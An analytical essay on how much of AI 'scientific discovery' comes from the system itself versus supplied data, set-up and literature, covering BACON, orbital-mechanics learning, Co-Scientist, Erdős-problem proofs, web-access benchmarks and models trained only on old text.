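Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* that BACON's designers had done the hard part themselves by selecting the relevant data. Kepler had many kinds of data and could have interpreted them in many ways, whereas BACON received only the two variables that appear in the law. Chalmers and colleagues accused the designers of "20-20 hindsight" (a passage Harkness highlights in *Salient Sentence Summary*). They also rejected the defence that a separate module could prepare the data for BACON, because they thought that perception was inseparable from the rest of thinking, even in principle.

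Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, looked closely at what the programs received. BACON.1 worked on three imaginary planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which its authors admitted they had "contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". Heeffer points out that the formula

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 3/5

also fits all three planets, and argues that BACON.1 missed it because its rules were designed to find Kepler's law. This rival is less impressive than it looks, since a quadratic has three adjustable numbers and can fit any three planets at different distances. A fourth planet would separate the two formulas. At Mercury's distance, the quadratic gives a period of about −0.02 years, which is impossible. But BACON.1 had no fourth planet, so its preference for Kepler's law came from its rules and not from the data.

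BACON.3 used realistic distances, close to Kepler's. Instead of periods, it received the angle between each planet and a fixed star, as seen from the Sun, and calculated how fast the angle changed. For the Earth, this is 0.986 degrees a day, or 360 degrees divided by the length of the year. Heeffer found no table of such angles in Kepler's book on the third law. Astronomers on Earth cannot observe these angles directly. They have to calculate them from a model in which the planets go round the Sun, so the data given to BACON.3 already contained the Copernican system.

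Cleaning the data can even change which law fits. BACON also rediscovered the law of refraction, which relates the angles of a light ray before and after it passes into water. BACON.4 received the sines of the angles, which are exactly the quantities that appear in the law. For many centuries, however, the main authority was a table of the angles by Ptolemy. Heeffer found that its figures for air and water fit

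r = (33n − n²)/4

perfectly, where n is the angle in air in tens of degrees and r is the angle in water in degrees. Real measurements would not fit so well, and Heeffer explains the match by an ancient practice of building tables from steadily shrinking steps. A program that searched for an equation in Ptolemy's table could have rediscovered this smoothing method instead of the law of refraction.

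### Simon's defence

Langley and Zytkow, who worked on BACON, acknowledge that people supply the program's variables and suggest their values, and they count its limited ability to design experiments among its weaknesses. Their main claim is about the search that starts once a scientist has the numbers.

Simon's best evidence for that claim predates the objection by Chalmers and colleagues. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1989), Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without telling them what the numbers represented. Four of them found Kepler's third law, and a fifth came very close. Records of the participants' work showed that they searched mainly through possible formulas, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

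The participants' records matter more than the four successes. They include intermediate attempts, which make it less likely that the participants simply remembered the law, and they allow a comparison of procedures as well as answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that BACON models one part of human discovery. But it also gives BACON's critics some support. Kepler had worked on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years when he found the law in 1618, whereas more than a quarter of the participants found it during an experiment. Much of Kepler's difficulty probably lay in producing the table or in deciding that these two columns belonged together.

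Heeffer goes further and denies that Kepler's discovery involved this kind of search at all. In the book that contains the third law, Kepler usually started with proportions from music or geometry and then compared them with observations. This is a good reason to doubt that Kepler worked like BACON, but it is not decisive, since Heeffer acknowledges that we do not know exactly how Kepler arrived at the law.

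BACON could also introduce new variables. In experiments that mixed hot and cold samples of water, mercury and alcohol, BACON.4 assigned each substance a number that made the results fit a formula. The first fit was true by definition, because the program had chosen the numbers to produce it. But the same numbers also worked in new combinations, which was the real test. They correspond to the substances' specific heats, the amount of heat needed to warm a unit mass of each by one degree. People had decided that the program should vary the substances, but they had not told it the specific heats.

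Bridewell and Langley (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, consider the field's most fundamental result to be that programs could make discoveries at all, since many academics had believed this required a "divine spark". King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, likewise thinks BACON mattered because it explained part of discovery as a series of operations, not because it rediscovered laws. On that view, the match with Kepler's law mainly confirms that the operations work.

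A similar dispute surrounded AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that explored mathematics. As Langley and Zytkow describe it, AM started from about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and produced new ones by specialising, generalising and combining them. It reached multiplication and prime numbers, and found the rule that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether the program had worked as Lenat described. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that much of AM's success came from Lisp, the programming language it used to express concepts. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a short piece of code often produces another meaningful concept. AM's results therefore depended partly on Lenat's choice of language, much as BACON's depended partly on the choice of columns.

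### Newton's force from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues started from positions over time instead of a table of averages. They used the orbits of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour steps over 33 years, and kept the last three years for testing.

For each pair of bodies, a neural network takes the displacement between them and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a force. The program applies this force to one body and the opposite force to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then divides the total force on each body by that body's number to get its acceleration, so the number plays the role of mass in Newton's second law, F = ma. Training adjusts the network and the masses until the calculated accelerations match the data.

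The researchers then used PySR, a program that searches for short formulas, to describe the forces that the network had learned. PySR tested more than 100 million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. The best was

**F** = −G m₁m₂ **r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement and r is its length. This is Newton's law, because **r**/r³ has the size 1/r² and points along the line between the bodies. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

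The masses the network learned were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The error was largest for bodies that have little effect on others. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so researchers can estimate it only from the body's pull on its neighbours. Mercury and Venus have no moons to pull on, which makes their masses hard to estimate.

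Lemos and colleagues say their method would not have worked without built-in assumptions. The program contained Newton's second and third laws, one mass-like number per body, and the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. It used only differences in position, so the law could not depend on where the solar system is. Random rotations during training discouraged laws that depend on direction. The researchers also put distances and forces on a logarithmic scale and limited PySR to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

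Some of this help settled parts of the answer in advance. A force that depends only on the displacement between two bodies, and rotates with it, must point along the line between them. PySR also received the distance r as a separate input, without which it could not have written the exact law, because calculating r³ from the three coordinates requires a square root. The system still had to find how the size of the force depends on the distance and the masses, which is a substantial part of Newton's law but far from all of his mechanics.

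The data also helped. They came from NASA's Horizons service, which gives positions calculated from orbits that astronomers have fitted to observations using the known laws of gravity, not the observations themselves. Like Ptolemy's table, the data therefore already depended on a theory, though in this case a good one. Testing the method on artificial orbits with a different force law would show whether it can find something its builders did not expect. Researchers similarly use altered physical laws to test whether language models rely on memory.

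### Accurate orbits without a force law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, removed most of this help. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets, to predict the next position in a sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The network treated these bins as arbitrary symbols, much as a language model treats words.

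The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the orbit's average position scores 0. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would score 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and it also predicted well 100 steps ahead.

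Kepler's ellipses would be enough for such predictions. To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed the "inductive bias probe", which examines how a network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples.

They first choose the state that should matter. In Newtonian mechanics, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components, and train a copy of the network on 100 examples. Repeating this with 100 sets of examples gives 100 retrained copies. Next, they run every copy on the same new orbits and compare its answers for pairs of situations. If m(x) is a copy's answer for situation x, the similarity of x and x′ is the average over all copies of

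−(m(x) − m(x′))².

If two situations are in nearly the same state, each copy should give them nearly the same answer, whatever quantity the researchers invented. Finally, they repeat the calculation with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the network generalises from the Newtonian state, its similarities should match the oracle's.

The retrained copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states. Unlike the linear probes used on AlphaZero, this test shows what the network relies on when it learns something new. In the board game Othello, the same test suggested that networks may instead rely on which next moves are legal, because they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. A network needs only that information to predict a legal move.

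Vafa and colleagues also tested the network's predictions of force directly. They retrained it on the true forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and used PySR to find formulas for its predictions in five samples, which they called galaxies.

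| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas leave out the distance. When an oracle made the predictions by looking up the two most similar true states, PySR found Newton's law in all five samples.

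The five formulas describe the same retrained network on different random selections of points, so the network's procedure did not change from one sample to the next. Vafa and colleagues write that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which is easy to read too literally. The differences between the formulas mainly show that no simple law fits its predictions.

The task also had the same flaw that Lemos and colleagues faced with Mercury and Venus. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so nobody could calculate the size of the force on it from its path alone, though the researchers made the task easier by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. Two other results are less open to this objection. In the test on our solar system, the researchers had rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes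 the effect of its mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the bodies' movements. This transformer did no better, and PySR's formula for its predictions was m₁/exp(r).

A language model may fail to apply Newton's law even when its training data includes it. The researchers gave three models from mid-2025 an orbit and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor, although the law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three. Much stronger models have been released since.

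### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transformer's failure partly to the division of space into bins. The network receives the bins as arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn which ones are neighbours. When Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe to Vafa and colleagues' network, the probe recovered the bins' positions with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. The network might store positions in a form that a linear probe misses, but if its distances are wrong, it cannot calculate a force from them. In a simpler task, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

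Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary numerical coordinates, where nearby points have similar values from the start. But to predict many steps ahead, the network has to use its own predictions as input, and its errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network better at correcting such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than networks that used bins. Vafa and colleagues had also tried numerical coordinates but found that bins worked better, perhaps because they had not added noise in this way.

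When the improved network could use up to 100 earlier positions, linear probes still recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9, compared with about 0.998 for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. This suggests a Keplerian method, in which the network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. When Liu and colleagues cut the window to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

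Two positions are enough because together they show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

**r**₃ = 2**r**₂ − **r**₁ + **a**(Δt)²,

where **a** is the acceleration at **r**₂. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the Sun. With so few points to fit a curve to, calculating the acceleration is the direct way to make a prediction.

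The formula also makes the probe's success less surprising. It can be rearranged to give **a** using only addition and subtraction of the two inputs and the prediction. A linear probe might therefore find the direction and strength of the pull along each axis in almost any network that predicts well from two positions. The probes also recovered the total size of the force, which is better evidence because it is not a simple sum of these quantities.

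Liu and colleagues' task was also easier because every star had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the star's mass varied by up to a factor of ten, and it cannot be worked out from two positions. A network would need at least a third position, or the mass itself, to predict the next step there. The two-position window is therefore not enough on its own to fix the earlier failure.

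Liu and colleagues also did not use the inductive bias probe, so the network may not use the force when it learns a new task. A sudden push halfway round an orbit would be a good test. A network that calculates forces from the last two positions should soon follow the new path, whereas one that fits an ellipse to the whole history would mix points from two different ellipses.

### How much the set-up supplied

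| System | Supplied by people | Found by the system |
|---|---|---|
| BACON.1 | Distances and periods chosen to fit the law, and rules for ratios and products | The exponents 3 and 2 |
| Lemos and colleagues | Newton's second and third laws, symmetry, one number per body, the distance | How the force depends on distance and mass, and the masses |
| Vafa and colleagues | Positions in bins | Accurate orbits, but no force law |
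| Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Numerical coordinates, noise, equal stars | The ellipse |
| Liu and colleagues, 2 positions | The same, with a shorter window | A readable force, but no written law |

The kind of help a system gets matters as much as the amount. Numerical coordinates and noisy training could help a system predict the motion of almost anything, whereas Newton's second and third laws are part of the theory that Lemos and colleagues set out to recover. The two-position window is in between. It doesn't refer to force or mass, but Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew Newton's equations need only the current and previous positions.

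Researchers who did not know this would have had to choose the window by how accurately the network predicted. Longer windows gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. They would therefore have chosen a network that had learned Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's force.

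## Language models that return results already in the literature

Listing what BACON's builders gave it shows how much help it had, but nobody can make such a list for a large language model, which has trained on much of the published scientific literature and can often search the web as well. When such a model gives the right answer to a research question, the answer may have been in its training data or search results.

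A model can arrive at a published result in three ways. In retrieval, it reproduces an existing solution that it found online or absorbed in training. In recombination, it assembles the answer entirely from published parts, without a source that had already combined them. In independent derivation, it works out the decisive step itself. These categories overlap, because every derivation uses published ideas, and a model may adapt a known argument to a problem its author never considered.

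A correct answer is compatible with all three. To tell them apart, it helps to know when the solution became available, what the model received, and whether it still succeeds without access to the solution. A specialist can also compare a proof's argument with older ones.

### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, which is a shell holding its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail determines which bacteria the phage can infect, usually a single species or only some strains of it.

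Phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs) are stretches of DNA in bacterial genomes that spread by exploiting phages. One family, the capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs), makes its own small capsids but no tails. These elements occur in many bacteria, and José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent years trying to find out how they spread from one species to another. Penadés and colleagues published the answer in Cell in 2025 (He, Patkowski et al.). Bacteria release the tailless capsids, which then attach to tails from different phages. The tail determines which species a capsid can enter.

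In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés explained why this had taken so long. His team had assumed that whatever leaves an infected bacterium is a complete particle, with a capsid and a tail. In some experiments the cf-PICIs copied themselves and filled their capsids but did not reach other bacteria, and the team thought the recipients lacked the right receptor. The breakthrough came from a strain of E. coli that carried several dormant phages. When a student deleted the phages one at a time, deleting one of them stopped the transfer but left the cf-PICI active. One phage could therefore activate the element while another supplied the tails.

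Before the team had published this, Google offered Imperial's researchers early access to Co-Scientist, a system built on its Gemini 2.0 model. Its AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, and refine the best ones. Penadés's colleague Tiago Costa first asked it about conjugation, another way bacteria exchange DNA. The hypotheses impressed Costa, but testing even the best one would have taken months. Penadés suggested asking how cf-PICIs spread across species, a question the lab had already answered.

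Two days later, Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether his computer had been compromised, and Google confirmed that it had not.

Co-Scientist is very unlikely to have retrieved the finished result. The team had kept it secret because they wanted to patent it, and the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that nobody in the team had shared the findings. But much of what led to the result was already public.

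### What Co-Scientist was given

Vahdat, Kohli and colleagues (2025), who introduced Co-Scientist in a preprint, report that the input was a one-page brief and two papers. One was the team's own 2023 paper on the cf-PICI family, and its title already describes the elements as stealing only the tails of phages. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the version published in Nature in 2026, describes the input in its account of this test as "only minimal background information", without mentioning there that it included the paper most relevant to the answer.

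Given that paper, only a short inference remains. A cf-PICI takes its tail from a phage, and phage biologists have known for decades that the tail determines the host. An element found in many hosts is therefore likely to use many kinds of tail. Penadés described the result similarly, saying that "everything was there" and that the system had made the connection. He blamed the team's own bias for missing it and thought Co-Scientist had the advantage of not sharing that bias.

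All this suggests recombination. The system deserves some credit for detail, since its output directed the researchers to the adapter and the connector, the two proteins that determine which tails fit a capsid. But the output did not include the idea that had eluded the lab, that capsids leave the cell without tails and acquire them outside. When the researchers asked in a second round how the particles would form, Penadés thought the reply was "crap". The Nature paper's statement that the hypothesis "precisely matched" the lab's main discovery is therefore too strong. The hypothesis matched the conclusion that cf-PICIs use tails from different phages, but not the account of how they do so.

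*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) compares Co-Scientist with other systems. According to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a post on the microbial ecology blog thinkmicrobe, seven other systems, including OpenAI's deep research tool and DeepSeek-R1, received the same information, and none suggested that capsids interact with tails. This is good evidence that the brief and the papers did not make the answer obvious to every model. However, the other systems took minutes and Co-Scientist took days, so the comparison does not show whether Co-Scientist's design or the extra computation made the difference.

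A more direct test would be to run Co-Scientist again with the 2023 paper excluded from both its input and its searches. If the tail hypothesis then ranked lower, the paper probably supplied a necessary part of it. Giving the same page to phage biologists outside the team would show how hard the step is for people who know the field but have not spent years on failed experiments.

The case is also a single success on a question that suited the system. Penadés called it the perfect test because all the pieces were available, and he thought both Google and the lab had been lucky. One match cannot show how often Co-Scientist would correctly answer other unpublished questions.

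The contrast between two days and many years, which made the story famous, is also misleading, because Co-Scientist produced a hypothesis, while much of the lab's time went into experiments, including those that showed the hypothesis was true. Still, a good suggestion at the start could have saved the team a long detour. Another of the five hypotheses was that cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation, which the team had never considered and began to investigate. A result from that investigation would be more informative than the match, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed the idea.

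### Erdős problems marked "open"

A mathematical proof can be complete without any experiment, but someone may already have found it. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. The site's label "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the "open" problems.

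In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, all 700 problems then marked open. The agent's proof-checking component passed 212 of its proofs as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded the 200 that they could clearly mark right or wrong.

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Marked open on the website | 700 |
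| Proposed solutions that people could grade | 200 |
| Correct for some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 5 |

The drop from 63 to 13 came from 50 cases in which Aletheia had solved a misstated or misread version of the problem, often a trivial one. None of these cases was removed because its solution was already in the literature.

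Eight of the 13 intended problems already had solutions. For five of them, Aletheia identified a solution in the literature. This open retrieval is useful because the website's readers did not know about these solutions. For the other three, Aletheia wrote its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues classify these three as "independent rediscovery", although the paper's abstract describes all eight as addressed by identifying previous solutions.

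To support the word "independent", Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had taken the proofs directly from the published solutions. This rules out the agent opening the paper and rewriting the proof, but the model could still have absorbed the solution during training, in which case the log might look just like a derivation. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", because the model reproduces someone's idea without attribution and perhaps without any trace of its source. A computer-checked proof doesn't help, because the checker confirms only that each step is valid.

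The number of solutions that seemed new also fell from nine to five as people searched further, because of what they found in the literature and not because of mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues report that the same thing happened to other groups, whose AI-assisted solutions to problems 1026, 333 and 281 were announced as new and then found to have precedents. Yet their table of results by all AI systems still lists 281 as a new solution, which shows how hard it is to keep such records consistent.

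An earlier solution in the literature does not prove that the model used it. A remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised this. A model that retrieved the remark would still have had to connect it to the problem, which is more than looking up an answer.

Problem 397 is more suspicious. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro combined with the theorem prover Aristotle later found the same one. People then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems may have learned the idea from discussions of that test. But two capable solvers can also find the same simple counterexample independently, so their agreement is weak evidence of a common source.

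Feng and colleagues explain that precedents turned up so often because many of the solutions were so easy that nobody would have paid attention if a person had found them. They think it highly plausible that people had already discovered even the five apparently new ones, perhaps as special cases of a more general theorem, and had not thought them worth publishing. Failing to find an earlier solution to an obscure problem is therefore weak evidence of novelty, since few people would have looked for a solution or written one down.

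### New answers from old arguments

GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 728 falls between retrieval and wholly independent discovery. Feng and colleagues list the problem among those that AI systems resolved autonomously, and report no earlier solution. But Kevin Barreto, a co-author of theirs who was partly responsible for the result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. The solutions to problems 728, 401 and 729 all seem to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, who took up these problems himself after GPT-5.2 Pro had produced its solutions.

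Mathematicians often apply known methods to new problems, so a proof that resembles earlier work can still have value. If Pomerance's argument needed only small changes, the result shows that the model could recognise where the argument applied and make those changes, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could have invented the method. To judge how much the model added, a specialist has to compare the two arguments step by step and identify the steps missing from the older one.

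This difficulty remains even when nobody has published the question. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems that they had kept unpublished so that no training data could contain them. Google DeepMind reports that Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result. A model can't repeat a published solution to such a problem, but an older paper may prove something very similar, so most of the argument in a correct answer could still come from published work.

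Of the five solutions that Feng and colleagues report as new, Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 is the best candidate for independent derivation. They found papers on closely related problems, but none that fully settled this one, and they could not identify a human argument that had obviously inspired the solution. The proof still uses a classical technique, but Aletheia and human mathematicians later generalised the solution into a research paper, which is some evidence that the argument was more than a lucky adaptation.

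### The same problems with and without the web

Researchers can usually only argue about where a single solution came from, but with many problems they can control what the agents can read and measure how this affects the results. In October, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, did this with 40 publicly posed mathematics problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and had since been solved.

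Seven AI agents attempted the problems under three conditions. Closed-book agents could not look anything up. Agents with "frozen retrieval" could search sources such as Wikipedia and preprint servers, but only for material that was public before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution. Live-web agents could read anything online. Each agent had three hours per problem and one attempt under each condition. To succeed, it had to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent checkers had to accept the proof.

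Some agents gave up within minutes, so Yao and colleagues also ran a version in which they kept telling the agent to continue until it submitted a proof, ran out of time or stalled. The table gives the results of that version.

| Agent | Closed-book, all 40 | Closed-book, after exclusions | Live web, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 24 |
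| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 2 |

The exclusions cover two ways a closed-book agent might already have the answer. Yao and colleagues removed a problem if its solution appeared on or before the model's training-data cutoff. They also removed it if an AI system from the same developer (the model's "lineage") had supplied the key mathematics. They reason that such a model has in effect seen the solution. For example, a developer might train a new model on proofs an earlier one wrote, long before anyone publishes them.

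This second rule matters a lot for OpenAI's models because OpenAI systems had supplied the key mathematics for 21 of the 40 problems. Together, the two rules left only 15 problems for GPT-6.1-sol. It solved 4 of those (27%) and 3 of the 25 excluded ones (12%). If it had been recalling solutions from OpenAI systems, we would expect it to do better on the excluded problems. The results therefore give no sign that contamination inflated its closed-book score, but the numbers are too small to rule this out, and the excluded problems may have been harder.

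The live-web results are much easier to interpret. Over both versions of the test, agents with web access solved problems 181 times, and in 167 of these cases they had fetched a page that contained or led to a known solution. On Erdős problem 152, for example, agents failed in all 28 attempts without the live web but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a proof in Lean. The 28 failures make it very unlikely that agents could have solved this problem without help, though in other cases an agent might have fetched a solution that it could have found itself.

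Frozen retrieval, which gave the agents access to older papers but not to the solutions, is the best test of recombination. If the agents had lacked only some published ingredient, this access should have helped. It raised the number of solved problems in only two of the 14 runs, by one and two problems, and lowered it in three. The models may already have learned the relevant papers in training, so the result does not show that older work was useless to them. But it does show that the large gain from the live web came from access to the solutions rather than to mathematics in general.

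The closed-book successes were also concentrated on a few problems. Across both versions of the test, agents without the live web succeeded 53 times, but on only eight problems, and 44 of these successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. A short construction is easier to find by search and to prove in Lean.

The closed-book scores underestimate what AI systems can derive. Each agent had one attempt and three hours on five processor cores, and an informal proof did not count even if it was correct. GPT-6.1-sol rose from 2 solved problems to 7, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0 to 4, when Yao and colleagues kept them working. A developer that spends far more computation on a problem may get a very different result.

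### Proofs with no known precedent

The 40 problems came from a larger set of 110 that were open at the start of 2026 and now have solutions. For 55 of the 110, the published materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics. AI has therefore proved many results for which nobody knows an earlier proof. OpenAI's models account for 46 of the 55, and most of the solutions appeared after June.

Yao and colleagues accepted a problem only if they could find no earlier solution, and a second reviewer tried to overturn each new entry. When they reviewed an earlier version of the set, they removed one problem because its answer was already in the literature. More earlier solutions may turn up, as they did for the Erdős problems, but probably not for most of the 55. The 110 include famous questions such as Sendov's conjecture and the cycle double cover conjecture. Many specialists had worked on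 these for decades and are very unlikely to have missed an earlier proof.

Even for a famous problem, the lack of a precedent shows only that an AI system did not retrieve a published solution. Its proof may still combine known results, as most human proofs do, and its developer may have given it hints that the published account leaves out. A complete record of the prompts, searches and earlier attempts would help show whether it received such hints. Training a model only on text older than the discovery would be a more direct way to rule out memorised solutions.

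Each new AI proof also makes later tests harder to run. Of the 40 problems that Yao and colleagues used, 34 already had public proofs in Lean. Future models may train on those proofs, so solving the same problems closed-book would no longer show that a model had found the answer without reading it.

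## Language models kept from the answer by old text, unlearning or invented laws

A closed-book test stops a model from looking up a proof, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training. Researchers have proposed three ways around this problem. They can train a model only on text older than the discovery, make a trained model forget the result, or invent a world with different laws, where the remembered answer is wrong.

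### The 1911 test

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI system on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He proposed this as a test of artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and said of current systems, "For now, the answer is clearly no." Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports a version with a 1911 cutoff, which most later discussions use.

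The choice of year affects how much is left to discover. In 1907 Einstein had the idea behind general relativity, that no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with either cutoff could have read the 1907 idea, and one with the later cutoff might also have read the prediction. Either model would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it. The mathematics of curved spaces already existed, but much of it was in German, French and Italian. Most of the old-text models below were trained on English, so they might fail because they had never read the mathematics they needed.

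### GPT-1900 and talkie

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It was trained on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), supposedly all from before 1900, though Hla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard model "includes some post-1900 data". Hla therefore trained a separate version on more strictly selected data, then for five passes on pre-1900 physics texts filtered to remove anachronisms.

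Another version, which *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes as the foundation for the physics reasoning models, was trained further on physics texts from before 1905. Some of those texts could contain one of the discoveries in question, because Max Planck introduced packets of energy in 1900 to explain blackbody radiation, the light that hot objects give off.

Hla then used reinforcement learning to train models on observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists evidence for blackbody radiation, radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to work out why its physics cannot explain them. This is a large hint, because the prompt picks out the important experiments and the task assumes the old theory is wrong about them.

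This version has a physics score of 0.58, and Hla saved it when its score peaked during training. Choosing the peak inflates the score. If chance alone made scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 0.08 too high on average.

A grader who knows modern physics can also pass on the answer during training. Suppose one response in a thousand happens to suggest that light comes in packets, and the grader rewards it. With further training, the model may give this response regularly. The model produced the idea, but the grader picked it out from the wrong ones.

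Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on recent web text. The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, though leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

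Part of the remaining gap may come from poor scans. In controlled experiments, models trained on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions using the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%.

Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far they have tried an easier test, writing programs in Python, a language created decades after the cutoff. They gave old-text models a few example programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case the prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus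 to write the function that moves each letter back. This required recognizing that decoding reverses encoding, but the prompt supplied nearly all the code.

### Leaks in old text

Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and name some of his laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. They explain that modern documents can carry the wrong date, and that old books can contain introductions or footnotes that editors added later.

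Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found another way for later text to get into the training data. Their model, TypewriterLM, could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to periodicals that had started before 1913. The catalogue dated each periodical by the year it began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

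Luo and colleagues also asked several old-text models about 1,744 historical events. In the table, an answer is correct if it shows real knowledge of the event, even if the year is wrong. The science scores are the basic models' results on the harder part of a school-level multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%. The other scores are for versions trained to answer questions.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | School science | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
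|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
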